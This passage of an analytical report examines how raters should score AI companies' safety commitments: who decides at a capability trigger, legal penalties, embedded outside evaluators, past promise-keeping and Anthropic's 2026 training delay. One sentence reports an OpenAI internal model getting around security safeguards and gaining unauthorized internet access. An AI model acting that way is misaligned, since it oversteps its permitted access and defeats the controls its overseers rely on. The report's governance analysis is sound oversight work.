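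Precise wording is only modest evidence that a company intends to keep a commitment. xAI set a precise limit and still released a model that exceeded it. A company that expects to break its promises has a reason to keep them vague, but so does an honest company that doesn't want to report every test that finishes a few days late. If raters deduct as much for a late test as for skipping a required pause, honest companies will write vaguer policies too.

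Wording can still affect a company's choice at the trigger. In the earlier model, the company pauses if $H + F > L$, meaning that its gain from pausing and the penalty for a breach outweigh its loss. If outsiders would recognize a breach only with probability $D$, the condition becomes

$$H + DF > L.$$

With $H = 3$, $L = 6$ and $F = 5$, the company pauses only if $D$ is above 0.6. Rewriting a vague clause so that $D$ rises from 0.3 to 0.9 would make it pause. If $F$ is zero, the wording has no effect on the decision.

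## Scoring the governance and law behind a commitment

A company whose model reaches a trigger may not want to make the promised response. It might do so anyway if the decision belongs to someone inside the company who loses little from a delay, or if regulators, courts and customers can penalize a breach.

In the earlier model, a company pauses if $H + DF > L$, and outside backing raises the penalty $F$ or the chance $D$ that outsiders recognize a breach. Decision rights determine whose loss counts as $L$. A chief executive with shares in the company may lose a lot from a six-month delay, while a trustee without shares loses almost nothing. A rater can score decision rights by following one decision from the test result to the release and recording who declares that the threshold has been reached, who can overrule that finding, who must be told and who has a veto.

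### One decision at Anthropic

Suppose tests suggest that a new Anthropic model could automate much of AI research. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic's own experts assess the danger and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues comment on the draft. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release go ahead. Afterwards they must promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose members, according to Anthropic (2026), hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors.

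The board and the Trust have a veto in one situation. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that rivals' models already create, both must approve the Risk Report. The veto is well placed, because a company under competitive pressure is likely to use this argument. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played "a major role". A change to the policy could also remove the veto. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, whose consent it does not need.

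The Trust has gained some power since the February 2026 rewrite. In April, Anthropic gave it the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The policy still gives it no power to order a pause.

The scaling officer approves decisions on development and release, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Risk managers in other industries usually separate the people who make decisions from those who challenge them. Stelling and colleagues read an earlier version of the policy and could not tell which of these roles the officer had. In the current version the officer clearly helps make decisions, so a rater shouldn't count the post as an independent check.

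### Decision rights at the other companies

The table lists the decision rights in the companies' documents alongside two sets of marks. SaferAI's marks for risk governance are based on older frameworks, including a version of Anthropic's from before 3.0. The Future of Life Institute's grades for governance and accountability date from July 2026.

| Company | Who decides | Who can block or reverse the decision | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute |
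|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and scaling officer | Board and Trust, in one situation | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Board | 35% | C |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Not stated | 12% | C- |
| Meta | A leadership team | Not stated | 15% | D+ |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | 16% | F |

OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group or decide without its participation. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove this override. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different one. As written, this is a broader check than Anthropic's veto, since it applies whatever argument the leaders relied on. However, it works only if the committee hears about a decision in time, because OpenAI's leaders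 do not need its approval before a release.

An outsider cannot find a clear chain of command in Google DeepMind's framework, though the company may well have one. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. At xAI, it found no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so this finding may not reflect the framework that xAI published later that month. The newer clause on acceptable risk still does not specify who makes the judgment.

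Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, ten score at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic score 75%. Far fewer have a person or committee whose job is to object. The median score is 0% for both a dedicated executive risk officer and a management risk committee. Only Anthropic scores above 25% for the risk officer. G42 scores 90% for the committee because it names the members of its Frontier AI Governance Board, who include its general counsel and its head of technology risk.

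These low scores are harder to excuse than the low scores for measuring risk. Nobody yet knows how to turn a benchmark result into a probability of catastrophe, whereas banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. A company that adopted the best governance provision from each of the twelve frameworks would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because companies haven't adopted practices that are already available. A company could also have better governance than its published documents show, and a rater can ask for internal documents before concluding that its governance is poor.

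### Audits and complaints from staff

Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that experts drafted the Risk Report, that colleagues commented and that the Trust received it promptly. The reviewer would not assess whether Anthropic was right to conclude that a model fell short of a threshold, which is the most important thing to check for an untriggered commitment.

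Procedural reviews still deserve some credit. They can show whether the required people took part in a decision, and a company that skips easy steps is unlikely to take harder ones. G42 scores 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance. OpenAI has third parties validate its security controls but does not promise an audit of whether it follows its framework. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, score 0% for internal audit. All twelve score 0% on whether they promise to let outside evaluators publish findings without interference.

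Employees can see things that no annual review will catch, such as a training run that continues after the company announces a pause. At Anthropic, staff can report suspected noncompliance anonymously, either to the scaling officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. The company promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It must promptly tell the board about a confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk, but it only "may" tell the public. A rater could therefore see a clean public record at a company whose board knows of several confirmed breaches.

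Since July 2026 Anthropic has had to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, where it previously shared them with all staff who had regular clearance. If each of 200 readers had an independent 1% chance of reporting a false statement, the chance of at least one report would be

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

The real chance is probably lower, because colleagues tend to stay silent for the same reasons. A few hundred informed readers are still a meaningful safeguard if they trust the reporting channel.

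A company's conduct may not match its written whistleblower protections. Stelling and colleagues score these protections at 25% for OpenAI and 75% for xAI, whose protections cover reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but finds that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A rater should check what has happened to people who complained before giving points for a policy.

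### What the law requires

In the first legal disputes over these frameworks, a good deal may depend on whether a company had to follow its own document or merely publish it. Three instruments address this directly:

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
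| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice, under the AI Act | Published in July 2025; the European Commission has had powers to fine since August 2, 2026 | Give the EU's AI Office a framework and implement it | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

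Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, which must also cover models the developer uses only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If a framework provides that the company "may" pause, a decision not to pause is hard to call a breach. Precise wording earns a company points on a rubric but also exposes it to fines, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording.

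The EU's Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, so Meta has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Unlike the American laws, the Code allows a signatory to proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but has to explain them to a regulator.

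A rater should credit Illinois SB 315 on the same basis as the other laws, by asking whether it is in force on the scoring date, whether it requires a developer to follow its own framework, and who can penalize a breach. The date matters because a fine under New York's RAISE Act cannot deter a breach in December 2026, before the act is in force, though it could affect how a company words the framework it will publish in January.

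The rater also has to find out which document the law covers. Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework and uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, mentions one of these documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework. If a promise to delay appears in the voluntary policy but not in the compliance document, a court might decide that SB 53 does not apply to the promise. A rater who treats every sentence a company publishes as legally backed will therefore give some commitments too much credit.

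### Comparing the cost of a breach with the cost of a pause

Suppose a hypothetical company expects a new model to earn $20 million a day in profit. Its framework requires a 90-day delay, so keeping the promise costs $1.8 billion. The company values the harm and liability it would avoid by waiting at $600 million. For waiting to make financial sense, the expected penalty for a breach must therefore be at least $1.2 billion.

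California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which the model would earn in 72 minutes. If a court treated each of the 90 days as a separate violation, the total would be $90 million, or 5% of the cost of the delay. On these figures, the fine has almost no effect on the decision.

Defenders of the law can reply that breaking a framework may cost a company more than the fine. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, so the company has to stay silent, admit the breach or risk a second violation. An admission gives investors and injured customers evidence to use in court, and some employees and business customers may leave. Suppose the company would lose $400 million in litigation and $600 million in business. With the $1 million fine, the total is $1.001 billion, which is still too little to deter the breach even if outsiders are certain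 to notice it.

EU law can change the result. If the company has annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is $1.2 billion, and the total penalty rises to $2.201 billion. The company now prefers to wait if

$$D > \frac{1.2}{2.201} \approx 0.55.$$

So a better than even chance of recognition would be enough if the company expected the maximum fine. At half the maximum, $D$ would have to exceed about 0.75. The Commission would also have to show that the company had violated its duties under the AI Act, which is harder than showing that it had ignored a sentence in its framework.

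#### Amending the framework instead of breaking it

A company has a third option besides keeping its promise and breaking it, which is to amend the framework before it releases the model. SB 53 allows this. The company has to publish a material change and its justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. Let $A$ be the cost of amending, mostly in lost trust. The company will choose whichever escape is cheaper, so it pauses only if

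$$H + \min(DF, A) > L.$$

If amending the framework costs the company $300 million, its reasons to wait are worth $900 million against $1.8 billion for not waiting, so it will amend. Tripling the fine for a breach would make no difference. The Code of Practice partly limits this option, because a signatory that deleted its promise to delay would still have to determine that the risks were acceptable and explain the change to the AI Office.

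The size of $A$ therefore matters at least as much as the size of the fine, and $A$ depends on how outsiders react. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after it dropped its promise to pause. These people had doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they thought the promise had value because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulatory intervention. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is unacceptably high and justifies a release anyway.

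Governments can also act without using a company's framework. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Losing a new product for an uncertain period could cost a company far more than a fine under SB 53. But the order did not penalize a broken commitment, and keeping commitments may not protect a company from a similar order. A rater should therefore give the order little weight as backing for any particular if-then commitment.

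### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic has allowed outside evaluators to work inside the company. Amodei promised this in September, and on October 15 Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), although Anthropic can require redactions.

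The arrangement has already produced a useful check on a trigger. One part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

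A rater with only the public report would probably have entered "not reached, according to the developer". After METR's review, the entry for the early warning should record that an outside evaluator found it plausible that the threshold had been crossed. The review let outsiders see how close the call was, though METR did not find that Anthropic had broken a promise.

The evaluators could not settle the question, even with this much access. Alongside the review, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Because the threshold is 2 and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3, two honest evaluators with the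 same data could disagree about whether the threshold had been met. Better access reduces the developer's control over the finding, but it does not fix an imprecise trigger.

Readers also have to take much of the finding on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying these confidential details could help rival developers speed up. That is a legitimate concern, particularly if the aim is to slow a race. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. A rater can therefore use the conclusion with some confidence but cannot check the reasoning.

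SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority. The last objection is the most serious for scoring. An evaluator that can report but cannot stop a release depends on the company's continued invitation, and the company has the strongest reason to withdraw that invitation when a costly trigger is near.

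The objection about independence has a partial answer. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of its models, and it published a less favorable conclusion than the company's own. Money could be a bigger problem with another Anthropic partner, Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses deploy AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

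Other developers have given outside evaluators less access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have since pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Amodei now proposes to include embedded evaluators in legislation, which could take away the company's power to remove them. Until such a law is in force, a rater should treat the evaluators' presence as good evidence about whether a trigger has been reached but weak evidence that the company will respond.

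### A scale for backing

A rater can summarize decision rights and enforcement on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Level | Backing |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company names no one who decides whether a model has reached the trigger or what happens next |
| 1 | Named executives decide, and they do not have to tell anyone outside management |
| 2 | Named executives decide but must inform the board or an independent trust, and staff have a protected way to report breaches |
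| 3 | A body outside management can block or reverse the decision |
| 4 | An independent body must approve the decision, and an outside authority can impose a penalty comparable to the cost of the promised response |

Each commitment gets its own level, because a company can protect some decisions better than others. Anthropic's promises to delay are at level 2, but a decision to proceed because rivals are just as dangerous is at level 3. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level is at level 3, because the board can reverse the leaders' decision. Meta's commitments are at level 1. Google DeepMind's and xAI's are at level 0 based on their published text. If someone at either company already makes these decisions, the company could move up by publishing who it is. None of the five companies has a commitment at level 4.

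OpenAI ranks above Anthropic here, although SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic first. Both also give credit for transparency, reporting channels and safety culture, while this scale mostly measures who can stop a release. The order would change if OpenAI's forthcoming framework weakened the board's role, or if Anthropic required its board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability, as Williams and Freund suggest.

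## Evidence available before the trigger is reached

Backing affects what a company would lose by breaking a commitment. The company's conduct is separate evidence, and some of it is available long before a model reaches the trigger. A rater can check how the company handled promises that have already come due and how far it has prepared to keep this one. Occasionally, a rater can also consider something the company gave up without having promised to.

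### The White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and developing ways to label AI-generated images and sound. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024, and gave a point for each indicator they found enough evidence for. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

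Scores averaged 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect what these companies would have done anyway. Six of the seven July signatories also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%.

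A zero may only mean that a company published nothing, since companies had not agreed to publish anything for most of the commitments. A score of 53% therefore doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. Other points were too easy to get. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for labeling, many of them because they make no models that produce images or sound. In effect, the study counted untriggered commitments as kept, and a rater who uses these scores as a record should remove the points given for them.

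Protecting model weights had the lowest average of the eight commitments, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it. The paper gives this average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits its other figures, because no company met more than two of the three indicators, and the average would be just under 21% even if the other five companies had all met two. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Companies may be keeping the easier promises and neglecting the harder one, or they may be protecting their weights without disclosing it, since security is the subject on which they have the best reason to say little. Public documents can't show which explanation is right.

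### Promises with dates

Twelve of the 20 companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 had published one by December 2025. That count includes any published late, so at most 60% met the deadline.

Anthropic has a longer list of goals with target dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it began publishing when it replaced its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund describe the roadmap as a list of non-binding safety goals, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic calls them "public goals" rather than commitments. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) still archives each one with its original wording and outcome.

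| Goal | Original target | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
| Choose long-term security projects | April 1, 2026 | Finished by April 2 |
| First phase of a simulated high-security workplace | May 15, 2026 | Postponed to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Finished by July 8 |
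| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Finished |
| Training oversight and alignment audits under Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly done; retired October 19 |
| Automated search for jailbreaks that matches outside testers | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |

Anthropic clearly met three of the seven original dates. It recorded two other goals as finished within a week of the target, postponed one by four and a half months and retired one. This is a respectable record for goals that include difficult research, although Anthropic graded itself. The clearest success is the search for jailbreaks, for which Anthropic had set its test in advance. It compared its automated system with paid outside testers on 24 combinations of question and safeguard, and the system did better on 23 and tied on one.

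The retired goal is harder to judge. Anthropic had planned to check samples of its training data routinely for conflicts with the constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. It stopped because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which is a sensible reason. It also admits that it tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to try to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". A rater can't tell from the published explanation whether Anthropic retired this goal for that reason.

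Anthropic announced the postponement ten days before the deadline and said it was moving the staff to more urgent security work. Raters should be careful about penalizing the delay, because a company that publishes dated goals will have more visible misses than one that publishes none.

### The transfer problem

Most of these promises require little sacrifice to keep, but a promise to halt development could require a great deal. The transfer problem is the difficulty of inferring from a developer's record on the easier promises whether it would keep the harder one.

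In the earlier model, a company keeps a promise if $H + DF > L$. Let $W = H + DF$ stand for everything it gains by keeping the promise. When outsiders see a company keep one, they learn only that

$$W > L.$$

Suppose the hypothetical company that would lose $1.8 billion from a 90-day delay spends $2 million on writing and publishing its framework on time. Outsiders learn that it was willing to spend $2 million to keep its word, but the delay would cost 900 times as much.

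A company reveals more by breaking an inexpensive promise than by keeping one. If it won't spend $2 million to keep a promise, there is little reason to expect it to give up $1.8 billion to keep another. Raters have therefore learned more from the Seoul signatories that never published a framework than from those that did.

A decent objection to this is that $W$ isn't the same for every promise, and a company has much more to gain from holding back a dangerous model than from publishing a document on time. Plenty of people who are late with paperwork would still behave well in an emergency. A missed deadline may also come from disorganization, which is a different worry because a disorganized company might not notice that a model had reached the trigger.

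A developer's record of keeping promises is most informative about a new promise when the old one had a similar cost and faced similar pressure from rivals, and when the same people make the decision. Having once held back a finished model for a month while a competitor sold a similar one is better evidence that a company would accept a six-month delay than having published ten reports on time. Records can also go out of date. A new chief executive may care less about a predecessor's promises, and a stock market listing brings in shareholders who never agreed to them.

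Anthropic's roadmap goals are mainly evidence that it can build safeguards on schedule. None of the goals in the table required Anthropic to stop selling or training anything, so they are weak evidence about what it would do if the safeguards were late.

### Preparing to keep the promise

Some companies start work on the response before a model reaches the trigger, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 protections. A rater can look for finished safeguards, named staff and a budget, which are harder to copy from another company than a paragraph on its website.

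Early preparations are stronger evidence of a company's intentions if the company would not have made them anyway. Better protection for model weights also keeps trade secrets from competitors, so a company has a commercial reason to pay for it. Filters that block dangerous requests sometimes block harmless ones and annoy paying customers. Building strict filters early is therefore stronger evidence than protecting weights, even if the security work costs more.

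Moving staff is easier to interpret, because skilled researchers are scarce and each one who leaves model development slows it. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff in recent months, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Outsiders would need to know the size of the original teams to judge how large a sacrifice this is. They could also check in a year whether the staff had returned to their old work.

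Early work can also show a company how much keeping its promise will disrupt its operations. In a simulated high-security workplace, Anthropic ran real workloads in prototype environments to measure how much productivity it would lose under extreme security. In May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. A company that has made these measurements is less likely to discover at the trigger that it can't tolerate the disruption.

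This exercise tested how Anthropic would work under strict security, not whether it could stop. A rehearsal of a halt would begin with a mock finding that a model had reached the trigger. Staff would then find out who gives the order, how long the training jobs take to stop, what happens to the reserved computers and what the company tells its customers. The company could publish the time it took and the problems it found without revealing anything about its models. A rater could ask each company whether it has run such a rehearsal. An actual pause is better evidence than a drill, and OpenAI had to pause work on Astra in August 2026.

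### What happened to Credit Suisse's plan

Banks have been preparing for their own emergencies for much longer. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed that the largest banks and their regulators should draw up resolution plans for dealing with a failing bank. A resolution plan is close to an if-then commitment. If the bank can no longer survive, the authorities will impose losses on its shareholders and creditors instead of turning to taxpayers.

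Credit Suisse was the first very large bank to test this system seriously. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes how ready the Swiss were in its review *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). FINMA, the Swiss regulator, had met intensively with its foreign counterparts since the summer of 2022. It had valued the bank twice for this purpose and cut the time needed to carry out the plan to five days. On Saturday, March 18, 2023, the foreign regulators received near-final legal documents. The plan would have wiped out the shareholders and turned more than 50 billion Swiss francs of debt into shares. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, a very large cushion.

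On Sunday, FINMA considered the bank no longer viable because it was running out of cash. The condition had been met, but instead of using the plan, the authorities arranged for UBS, the other big Swiss bank, to buy Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. The government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS absorbed the first 5 billion. It also issued an emergency decree so that neither bank's shareholders could vote the deal down. Some investors still lost heavily, including the holders of bonds with a face value of roughly 16 billion francs. UBS gave up the guarantee that August.

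The authorities thought a merger would calm the markets faster. Nobody knew how investors would react to such a large conversion of debt, or whether customers would trust the rebuilt bank. FINMA has said it would have carried out the plan if the merger talks had failed.

A month later, FINMA published a study of the country's most important banks covering the period before the rescue. Credit Suisse had earned full marks for its resolution planning, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). Those marks may well have been deserved, since the foreign regulators had confirmed that they were ready and the Financial Stability Board found no serious remaining obstacle. But the marks were for being able to carry out a plan, and they did not predict whether anyone would choose to do so when a more comfortable option appeared.

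An AI company that reached its trigger would probably have easier options too. It could release the model only to selected customers, or adopt a new safeguard that its engineers think is probably good enough. Its leaders would also be more tempted to take such options than the Swiss officials were, because the officials did not own the bank.

The Financial Stability Board still credits the planning with giving the Swiss a workable alternative, and the valuations and foreign contacts helped them act quickly whatever they chose. It concludes that the framework is sound, though it designed that framework itself. It wants authorities to practice making decisions as well as carrying them out. The Swiss had prepared in detail for one way of rescuing the bank, but because of its size and complexity, they had not planned for selling all of it to a private buyer within the resolution process.

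A company that rehearses a halt should therefore include the chief executive and the board, and have them debate a tempting alternative to halting. A rater could credit a purely technical drill as evidence that the company is able to halt, but should give it little credit as evidence that the company would choose to.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down. In his essay, he writes that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (paragraph reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, so this model was far from release. Ortutay's (2026) headline, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, correctly referred to training,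 while Nolan's referred to the release of a model.

Anthropic's pause on general releases was a separate step. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the pause will last until the company's misuse classifiers improve and that it delayed some launches. A rater should record the two steps separately because outsiders can check only the pause on releases.

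Anthropic presented the training delay as voluntary, which seems right, but only because of the competitor clauses in its promises to delay. Constantin notes that weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, which appears to satisfy the capability part of those promises. The promises also require either a clear lead over competitors or strong safety measures at all of them, and Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

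#### The favorable reading

Anthropic gave up six weeks that it can't get back, which is almost half of its lead if its nearest rival is three months behind. Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI, by contrast, delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. Stopping before an incident is closer to what an if-then commitment requires.

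The delay also took Anthropic researchers away from model development, as RogerDearnaley points out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Another commenter, Jacob Young, argues that if the company publicly announced a delay but secretly carried on, somebody inside would probably expose it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The company had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. This is probably the same delay. Companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so the disclosure deserves more trust than an essay.

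#### The skeptical reading

Nobody outside Anthropic knows when the training would otherwise have started. A third commenter, Archimedes, asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the weeks of the delay on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay hardly set the company back.

The timing also suited Anthropic. It had already raised $81 billion and listed its shares on November 19. It was facing protests outside its headquarters and criticism from safety researchers who had once supported it, and Amodei used the same essay to ask Congress for new laws. Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, and a company's shares don't usually rise after it makes a painful sacrifice. The rise is weak evidence, though, because investors could already have read in the prospectus about a delay, and rumors about an Anthropic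 breakthrough in breaking encryption had been circulating all weekend.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its own interests, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

#### How much credit it deserves

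The favorable reading seems somewhat more likely, mainly because of the staff moves and the prospectus. But the delay is weak evidence of how Anthropic would handle a long pause. Anthropic chose when to make this sacrifice, and a company can choose a time when stopping does it little harm. A trigger could be reached when a finished model is waiting and a rival is about to release its own.

Amodei's proposals also give a rough idea of how much Anthropic will do alone. He wants every company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait by itself, though he says this may get longer. That is reasonable for a company that worries about falling behind, but a rater shouldn't treat Anthropic's support for a long wait required by law as evidence that it would accept one voluntarily.

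A rater could improve on both readings by asking for the training schedule from before the decision and for records of what the reserved computers did in the meantime. METR's embedded evaluators may be able to see some of this. January will be a better test, because Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. An extension would be stronger evidence than the original six-week delay, since Anthropic would be giving up more time after its rivals had had a chance to catch up. If training starts on schedule, outsiders will need the evaluators to tell them whether the safeguards were ready.

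## Discounting credit by the chance that a commitment is kept

Developer A's range of 3 to 7 shows how many points depend on untested promises, but not where A is likely to end up. A rater willing to estimate that can give discounted credit, which is face-value credit multiplied by the chance that the company will keep the commitment. None of the main raters publishes such an estimate. The Future of Life Institute wrote in July 2026 that the conduct of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", but did not quantify how unreliable they are.

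A company can fail to keep an if-then commitment in three ways. It can weaken the commitment before the capability arrives, miss or deny that a model has the capability, or declare the trigger reached and then not respond. The illustrative formula below, which no rater uses, has a factor for each.

$$\text{credit} = V \times s \times d \times k$$

- $V$ is the face-value credit, or what the commitment is worth if the company keeps it.
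- $s$ is the chance that the commitment is still in force when the capability arrives.
- $d$ is the chance that the company then recognizes and declares that a model has reached the trigger.
- $k$ is the chance that the company then carries out the response.

Alaga and colleagues likewise grade a framework's effectiveness separately from the company's adherence to it. The formula multiplies the two instead of averaging them, so even an excellent commitment earns no credit if it has no chance of being kept.

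Each probability applies only to companies that passed the previous step. Suppose 100 companies are in A's position, with $s = 0.64$, $d = 0.8$ and $k = 0.625$. When the capability arrives, 64 of them still have the commitment. About 51 of those declare that the trigger has been reached, and 32 of those respond, so the discount is 0.32. A rater who estimated $k$ from all 100 companies would get 0.32 for $k$ alone. Multiplying that by $s$ and $d$ would penalize the same failures twice and lower the discount to about 0.16.

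A company that intends to back out may well weaken its commitment early, while few people are watching. Companies that still have the commitment when the trigger arrives are probably more reliable than average, so $k$ should usually be higher than a rater's general impression of the industry would suggest.

### The discounted scores of A, B and C

The three developers and their figures are invented, but each figure follows from a stated assumption. A has a 20% chance of weakening its commitments each year, B has a 10% chance, and the capability arrives in two years, so $s = 0.8^2 = 0.64$ for A and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for B. Both have an 80% chance of declaring the trigger.

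| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed practice (of 6) | 3 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Face-value credit, $V$ (of 4) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Still in force, $s$ | 0.64 | 0.81 | |
| Declared, $d$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Carried out, $k$ | 0.625 | 0.75 | |
| Discount, $s \times d \times k$ | 0.32 | 0.49 | |
| Discounted credit | 1.28 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Score (of 10) | 4.28 | 4.99 | 4 |

With the discount, B ranks first, A second and C third. A ranked first under full credit and last under no credit. C has promised nothing, so the estimates don't affect its score.

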